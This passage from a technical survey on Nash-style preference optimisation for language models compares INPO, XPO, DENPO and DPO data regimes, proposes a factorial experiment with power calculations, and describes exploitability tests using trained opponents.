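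The larger DNO run used ten times as many prompts as the smaller run and drew on a mixture of six datasets. After three rounds its length-adjusted win rate was 21.8, slightly below the smaller run's 22.6. The larger run reached 33.1 after six rounds, but the smaller run stopped at three, so the later gain may have required the extra prompts or only the extra rounds.

### Data differences between INPO, XPO and DENPO

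Although Nan and colleagues used the same prompts for every method, the training pairs were very different.

| Method | Responses available for pairs | Source | Selection | Estimated training pairs per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 16 per prompt | 8 from the current policy, 8 from the reference policy | top 70% by reward margin | 28,000 |
| INPO | 8 per prompt | current policy | top 70% by reward margin | 14,000 |
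| DENPO | 2 per prompt | learner and explorer | none | 20,000 for each of two policies |

The last column is inferred from the number of optimiser steps. INPO took 109 steps per round, which is consistent with 14,000 pairs (70% of 20,000) in batches of 128. At the same batch size, XPO's 217 steps correspond to about 28,000 pairs, and DENPO's 311 steps to about 20,000 each for the learner and the explorer.

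XPO therefore had twice as many responses as INPO and apparently twice as many training pairs, yet it scored lower. Its extra responses added variety but were of lower quality, because they came from the reference policy, which does not improve during training. The filter may have made this worse. A pair with a strong response from the current policy and a weak one from the reference policy has a large margin, so the filter is likely to keep it, even though the current policy already favours the better response.

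The comparison between INPO and DENPO confounds several properties of the data. INPO's tournament used ten comparisons per prompt, the number needed to find the best and worst of eight responses. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best and worst of eight are on average 2.8σ apart, while two random responses are only 1.1σ apart. INPO's pairs therefore differed much more in reward than random pairs would.

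INPO's filter also removed prompts. If each prompt supplied one pair, INPO trained on 14,000 prompts per round and DENPO on all 20,000. The filter drops prompts whose eight responses score alike, including easy prompts that the model always answers well and hard ones that it always answers badly. DENPO's lead at its best setting could therefore come partly from training on the prompts that INPO discarded.

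### The quality of the chosen response

Direct studies of preference data emphasise quality more than variety. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) combines a theoretical analysis with experiments on several tasks. Raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, whatever the quality of the rejected ones. The quality of the rejected responses had a relatively limited effect. According to the analysis, a large contrast between the two responses helps mainly because the chosen response tends to be better when the contrast is large.

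The same paper finds that online DPO effectively reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A short calculation shows how this can happen. At the start of a round anchored at the current policy, DPO moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l).$$

If both responses are independent draws from π, the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over all draws is zero. The winners and losers together make up all the draws, so the average for the losers is minus the average for the winners. The first step is therefore on average twice the step of fine-tuning on the winners alone. The argument fails when another model wrote the responses, and it weakens as the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch.

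Results with a teacher's responses are consistent with this limit. Rosset and colleagues' model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 11.6 after fine-tuning on GPT-4-Turbo's answers alone, compared with 19.5 after offline DPO. The learning rates differed, but the gap suggests that rejected responses are useful in this setting, even if exactly how bad they are matters little. High-quality preferred responses are not always enough. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues described earlier, offline training on pairs from the final live policy improved the starting model only slightly.

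Other work finds that the rejected response does matter when there are many samples to choose from. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted the responses to each prompt into seven positions on a normal distribution of rewards, then built a DPO training dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of positions. Rejected responses two standard deviations below the prompt's mean reward worked best. Choosing them allowed performance to keep improving as the number of samples per prompt grew.

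This result matters little for runs with eight responses. The worst of eight is on average only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and about one prompt in six would have a response two or more standard deviations below. With 100 samples the worst is typically 2.5 standard deviations below, so always picking the lowest score would select a response below the best position. A developer who increases the number of samples and keeps training on the extremes therefore changes both the difficulty of the pairs and their variety.

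Filtering can also improve quality without adding variety. *When Data is the Algorithm* removes pairs whose rejected response has at least as high a reward as the chosen one. fDPO, a method described in the survey, drops a pair when the policy's own response scores higher than the dataset's preferred response. Rosset and colleagues compared DPO on 63,000 pairs with DPO on the 42,000 that had a clear margin, and the smaller set raised the raw win rate from 9.6 to 11.6. That gain is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two models' results on individual prompts are unrelated.

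These studies show that better chosen responses improve DPO. No published experiment has shown that diversity causes the game-based methods' gains, because each comparison that adds diversity also changes the quality or quantity of the data, or the loss.

### Varied data and varied answers

A diverse training set does not necessarily produce a model with diverse answers. Suppose that half of the responses in a dataset are lists and half are prose, and that the labeller gives lists a reward lead of 0.05. This even split allows the most precise estimate of the labeller's small preference, which makes it easier to learn. Regularisation is weak at β = 0.0025, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and prose almost disappears.

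Variety in the training data and variety in the model's answers need separate measurements. A developer can check the data by examining the pairs that remain after filtering. To check the answers, the developer samples several responses to each prompt from the trained model and counts the distinct approaches. Benchmarks that score one answer per prompt, such as AlpacaEval 2, cannot detect a loss of variety among answers to the same prompt.

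With on-policy sampling, a loss of variety in the responses also reduces the variety of the next batch. In DNO, the number of pairs in which one student response beat another fell from 62,900 to 10,900 between the second and third rounds, although the number of prompts and samples stayed about the same. This may be because the student's responses became more alike. But their average score also rose from 4.6 to 5.3 out of 6, which left less room for one good response to beat another by a full point. Measuring how much the responses differ before any scoring or filtering would distinguish between these two explanations.

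## Running a comparison that separates the explanations

To separate the explanations, researchers have to change one ingredient at a time and state in advance what each explanation predicts. In the table, "the gain" means a new method's lead over iterative DPO.

| Explanation | Change that should remove the gain | Change that should leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Train the baseline on the responses that the new method found | Give the new method the DPO loss but keep its way of finding responses |
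| Cyclic preferences | Replace pairwise labels with labels from a scalar reward fitted to them | Compare the policies at equal KL divergence |
| Bounded payoffs | Give the baseline a bounded target, as in online IPO | Replace pairwise labels with scalar ones |
| On-policy sampling | Give both methods live samples, or the same fixed data | Give the new method the DPO loss but keep its live samples |
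| Data diversity | Restrict both methods to responses from the current policy | Give the new method the DPO loss but keep its mixed responses |
| Tuning | Give every method the same number of trial settings | Repeat the original settings with new random seeds |

Some of these changes test two explanations at once. Online IPO takes the same gradient steps as self-play, so it would also capture any benefit from cycles. The test of bounded payoffs therefore needs labels without cycles. Training the baseline on another method's responses gives it both the rare responses that exploration found and any extra variety. To separate these two effects, the experimenter has to check whether the baseline would rarely have written the useful responses itself.

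### Sixteen versions of training

A factorial experiment runs every combination of the settings under study. Four factors with two levels each give 16 versions.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | iterative DPO | INPO |
| Sampler | fixed: the starting model writes all responses | live: the latest policy writes each batch |
| Response pool | current sampler only | half from earlier checkpoints |
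| Oracle | scalar | pairwise |

Suppose each run uses 60,000 prompts in three rounds of 20,000. In the fixed versions, the starting model answers all 60,000 before training begins, while in the live versions, each round's policy answers that round's prompts. All versions use the same prompts and the same number of responses, labels and gradient steps. A shared limit on response length keeps the total number of generated tokens similar, and the experimenter should report any remaining difference.

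In the mixed pools, each response has a 50% chance of coming from an earlier checkpoint. After the first round, the live versions can use policies from earlier rounds. In their first round, they can use checkpoints from the fine-tuning that produced the starting model, as can the fixed versions throughout. Earlier checkpoints usually produce worse answers, which could hide a benefit of variety, so the experimenter should record the average oracle score of the winning responses in every version.

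The two oracles should differ only in whether their labels can form cycles, but a separately trained reward model would also differ from the pairwise model in accuracy. One solution is to sample eight responses to each prompt, obtain the pairwise model's probabilities for all 28 pairs, and fit Bradley-Terry scores to them. The pairwise versions draw labels from the original probabilities, and the scalar versions draw them from the fitted ones. Training uses two of the eight responses, picked at random so that they remain independent draws, as INPO requires. If the fitted probabilities nearly match the originals, any cycles are too weak to explain much, and the experimenter can drop this factor before training, which leaves eight versions.

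Changing the sampler or the pool also changes INPO's opponent, because INPO's labels compare each response with one the opponent wrote. With fixed data, the opponent is always the starting model, and with a mixed pool it is a blend of current and earlier policies. INPO's derivation requires live samples from the current policy, so its loss may help with those samples but do little with others.

Every version needs the same tuning budget, such as four trial settings of β and the step size or learning rate. The trials should run for all three rounds, because Nan and colleagues found that DENPO trailed INPO on AlpacaEval 2 after one round and led after three. The experimenter picks the best setting on separate validation prompts and trains the final policies with new seeds, so that a lucky trial doesn't count towards the result.

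### Equal distance and best settings

Comparing two methods, each at its best setting, shows which one a developer should use, but not whether it won only because it moved further from the reference policy. Setting β to the same value in both losses doesn't solve this, because β has a different effect in each. The experimenter should instead save checkpoints throughout training, estimate each one's KL divergence from the reference policy, and compare win rates at the same divergence.

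The two comparisons can give different results. If INPO leads at its best setting but not at equal divergence, its advantage is that it can move further from the reference policy before its answers get worse. If it leads only at equal divergence, it improves more for the same divergence, but DPO catches up by moving further.

### Dividing a ten-point advantage

The scores in this table are invented. They are win rates for eight versions that share one oracle.

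| Sampler and pool | DPO (invented) | INPO (invented) | INPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, current sampler only | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| Fixed, mixed | 41 | 42 | 1 |
| Live, current sampler only | 45 | 49 | 4 |
| Live, mixed | 46 | 50 | 4 |

A paper that compared only the first DPO score with the last INPO score would report a ten-point advantage. The mixed pool accounts for one of those points, since it adds 1 in every row. How the other nine divide between sampler and loss depends on which changes first. Switching DPO from fixed data to live sampling adds 5 points, and then switching to the INPO loss adds 4. In the opposite order, the loss adds 1 and live sampling adds 8.

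The difference is an interaction of 3 points, which appear only when a run has both live sampling and the INPO loss. Averaging over the other settings gives 6.5 points to the sampler, 2.5 to the loss and 1 to the pool. These add up to 10 only because averaging splits the interaction equally between the sampler and the loss, which the data don't require. Reporting the loss's effect under each sampler is more useful. A developer who already samples live would gain 4 points from switching to INPO, and one with a fixed dataset would gain 1.

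The order of the changes would not matter without an interaction. For example, if INPO's lead were 2 points in every row, the loss would account for 2 points whichever change came first.

### How many runs a three-point effect needs

The number of runs depends mainly on how much scores vary between runs of the same method. For a simple comparison of two methods, the number of runs per method is approximately

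$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{\Delta^2}+1,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The added 1 roughly corrects for having to estimate $s$ from the same runs.

Nan and colleagues found standard deviations from 0.4 to 3.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 with gpt-4o-mini as judge, and from 1.9 to 5.4 on Arena-Hard. The table gives the requirements for an effect of 3 points. The last two columns assume all 16 versions and at least two runs of each, since a single run gives no estimate of the variation.

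| Standard deviation between runs | Two methods: runs of each | Average effect of one factor: runs per version | Interaction of two factors: runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.1 | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| 5.4 | 52 | 7 | 26 |

The factorial design estimates average effects efficiently because every run contributes to all four estimates. At a standard deviation of 3.1, three runs per version, or 48 in total, are enough for the average effects. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take 144 runs. A three-round INPO run took Nan and colleagues about 21.5 GPU-hours. At that rate, the final runs would take about 1,000 GPU-hours for the average effects and 3,100 for the interactions. Tuning and the extra pairwise labelling would add to both figures.

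More runs do not reduce the error from sampling prompts. If per-prompt score differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the earlier example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,400 prompts, far more than AlpacaEval 2 has.

### Training opponents to beat the finished policy

These scores don't test a worst-case claim, because the benchmark opponent never adapts. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluation against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that another player could exploit. A direct test is to freeze each finished policy and train new opponents to beat it.

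*Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that freezing one side turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The opponent and the frozen policy each answer a prompt, and the opponent's reward is the oracle's probability that its answer wins. For the board game Diplomacy, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) started training the opponent with the frozen agent's architecture and weights. Training became unstable when the opponent's choices grew too predictable, and a term that rewarded randomness was critical for preventing this instability. The best opponent scored at least 54% against one frozen agent, compared with the 14.3% expected from an even match among seven players.

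For a language model, the experimenter should start opponents from several places, including the frozen policy, the reference policy and a different model. The result is the lowest win rate that the frozen policy $\pi$ has against any of them. If $S$ is the set of trained opponents, then

$$\min_{\pi'\in S}P(\pi\succ\pi')\;\ge\;\min_{\text{all }\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The left-hand side is an upper bound on the policy's true worst-case win rate, because a stronger opponent may exist outside $S$. If the best trained opponent holds the policy to 38%, the true worst case is at most 38% and could be 10%. Every policy wins half the time against itself, so the worst case is already known to be at most 50%, and a result above 50% adds no information about it. The experimenter should also choose the strongest opponent on one set of prompts and measure the policy's win rate against it on another,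 because picking the lowest of several noisy estimates would make the policy look more exploitable than it is.

A higher bound for one method doesn't prove that the method is more robust, because opponent training may have gone worse against it. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), for example, two of the reinforcement-learning methods produced agents that were less exploitable than a supervised one when the opponents were built from a small number of samples. The ranking was less clear with the best opponents found for each agent.

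The experimenter should give the opponents of every finished policy the same training budget and report how the win rate changes as they train. *Approximate exploitability* suggests measuring a policy's strength by how much training an opponent needs to exploit it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tracked how exploitable a poker agent was during its training by training opponents against saved checkpoints. The opponents' average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced checkpoints. The experimenter could also run the procedure on a policy with a planted weakness. If the opponents don't find that weakness, they are unlikely to find subtler ones.

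The same opponents give a lower bound on the duality gap. Since the gap is twice the regret, any opponent $\pi'$ implies

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)\ge 1-2J_\beta(\pi,\pi').$$

For example, suppose that the frozen policy wins 42% of the time, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 20, the opponent's is 30, and β = 0.0025. Then $J_\beta=0.42-0.05+0.075=0.445$ and the gap is at least 0.11. If the opponent's divergence were 60, $J_\beta$ would be 0.52 and the lower bound on the gap would be negative, and therefore uninformative. The opponent would still beat the policy, but its larger KL penalty would outweigh its advantage in win rate in the regularised game.

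A trained opponent may also win by exploiting the oracle's errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trained policies to search for comparisons on which an evaluator might reverse the true preference. With no human labels during training, it used disagreement among several preference models as a sign of likely error. In tests with a synthetic oracle, the trained policies produced more comparisons that both had high disagreement and reversed the oracle's preference.

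Such wins count towards the duality gap, which the training oracle defines, but they do not show that people would prefer the opponent's answers. An independent judge should rescore the strongest opponents, ideally with human labels for comparisons where preference models disagree.

The test alone also cannot isolate cyclic preferences. With a scalar oracle, the strongest opponent gives higher-scoring answers, so a low win rate means that better answers exist. The cycle explanation would gain support if an INPO policy won more often against trained opponents than a DPO policy of similar average quality did, under the pairwise oracle but not under the scalar one.

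### What researchers have measured so far

Trained opponents are an established tool in game research. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly in small poker games. In larger games, it trains a new opponent against the frozen policy at every evaluation checkpoint and also reports head-to-head matches. No published language-model experiment appears to have done the same, and the closest attempts use weaker opponents or smaller games.

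Tiapkin and colleagues measured worst-case regret in a synthetic game whose preferences do not fit a Bradley-Terry model. Over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox did best and online DPO diverged. For language models, they compared the trained policies head to head, using a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge.

| Policy | Lowest win rate | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 5.7% | Nash Prox |
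| Online IPO | 43.7% | Nash Prox |
| Online DPO | 46.6% | Nash Prox |
| Nash Prox | 53.4% | online DPO |

Without the KL penalty, online IPO's duality gap under this judge is therefore at least about 0.13, and online DPO's is at least 0.07. Nash Prox beat every opponent, so the tournament gives no positive lower bound on its gap. Online DPO failed in the synthetic game but won 52.8% of comparisons against online IPO on the language task, so poor worst-case performance in a small cyclic game did not predict a poor chat policy.

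Horwitz and colleagues tested each policy against eight fixed opponents: the starting model, the same model at four other sampling temperatures, and three off-the-shelf chat models. They reported the mean win rate and the mean on the worst quarter of prompts. The second measure shows whether a policy fails on particular prompts, but none of the opponents was trained to find the policy's weaknesses.

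Wu, Huang and colleagues define a duality gap for MNPO that measures how much a player could gain by switching policy while the opponents stay fixed. This measure can miss serious weaknesses. In the three-response cycle, if all the opponents answer B, a policy that always answers A cannot improve, so without a KL penalty its gap is zero, even though an opponent that answers C would beat it nine times in ten.

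The theory also offers little help in place of a measurement. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sample $N$ responses to a prompt, compare all the pairs and compute the equilibrium among those responses, without training the model. They prove that, if $N$ is large enough, the duality gap without a KL penalty is at most

$$3\,\varepsilon\,C_{\rm uni},$$

where ε is the preference model's typical error and $C_{\rm uni}$ is one over the reference policy's probability for its rarest response. The gap can never exceed 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound is informative only if every possible response has a probability of at least 30%, which no language model satisfies.

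Hosseini and colleagues report win rates against reference answers instead of gaps. With 64 samples per prompt, the win rate on UltraFeedback rose from 23.9% to 48.8%. The pool already contained the responses that one player could switch to, and the equilibrium's gap within that pool is zero by construction. Any useful test therefore needs responses from outside the pool.

Exploitability is easier to estimate when a policy has few options. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) studies policies that choose among a set of agents, and estimates exploitability by averaging the best opponent's payoff over test contexts. A language model can write far too many responses for this calculation.

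### A version for a small budget

With about 12 runs, an experimenter can cross two losses with two samplers and train each of the four versions three times. All four use the current sampler's responses and a scalar oracle. If each run needs as much compute as INPO's, the experiment takes about 260 GPU-hours before tuning. If the standard deviation of scores between runs is 3.1 points, it has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of loss or sampler of 5.7 points, a difference of 8.1 points between two particular versions, or an interaction of 11.4 points.

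In the invented example, the sampler's average effect of 6.5 points would probably be significant, but INPO's 4-point lead under live sampling probably would not. A developer who has already decided to sample live can use all 12 runs to compare live DPO with live INPO, which lowers the smallest detectable lead from 8.1 points to 5.6.

The opponent test also has a cheap version. Hosseini and colleagues use the fact that, without a KL penalty, one of the best replies to any policy is a single response to each prompt. The experimenter can therefore search for that response instead of training an opponent:

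1. For each of 200 prompts, collect 64 candidate responses from the starting model, the other finished policies and an unrelated model.
2. Compare each candidate with four responses from the policy under test, and keep the candidate that wins most often.
3. Compare the chosen candidate with four new responses from the same policy, and report the policy's average win rate.

This takes 52,000 comparisons per policy, or 104,000 judgements if the oracle evaluates each pair in both orders. Because the last step uses fresh responses, lucky wins during the search don't count. The result is again only an upper bound on the worst-case win rate, and probably a looser one than a trained opponent would give.

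The small version has no pairwise labels and no mixed pool, so it cannot test cyclic preferences or data diversity. It has no online IPO runs, so if INPO leads under live sampling, the reason could be bounded payoffs, INPO's second anchor, or both. A null result would not rule out effects of several points. The small version uses only one base model and one scalar oracle, so the ranking might not hold for others. A policy that holds up against 64 candidates per prompt may still be far from the Nash policy.
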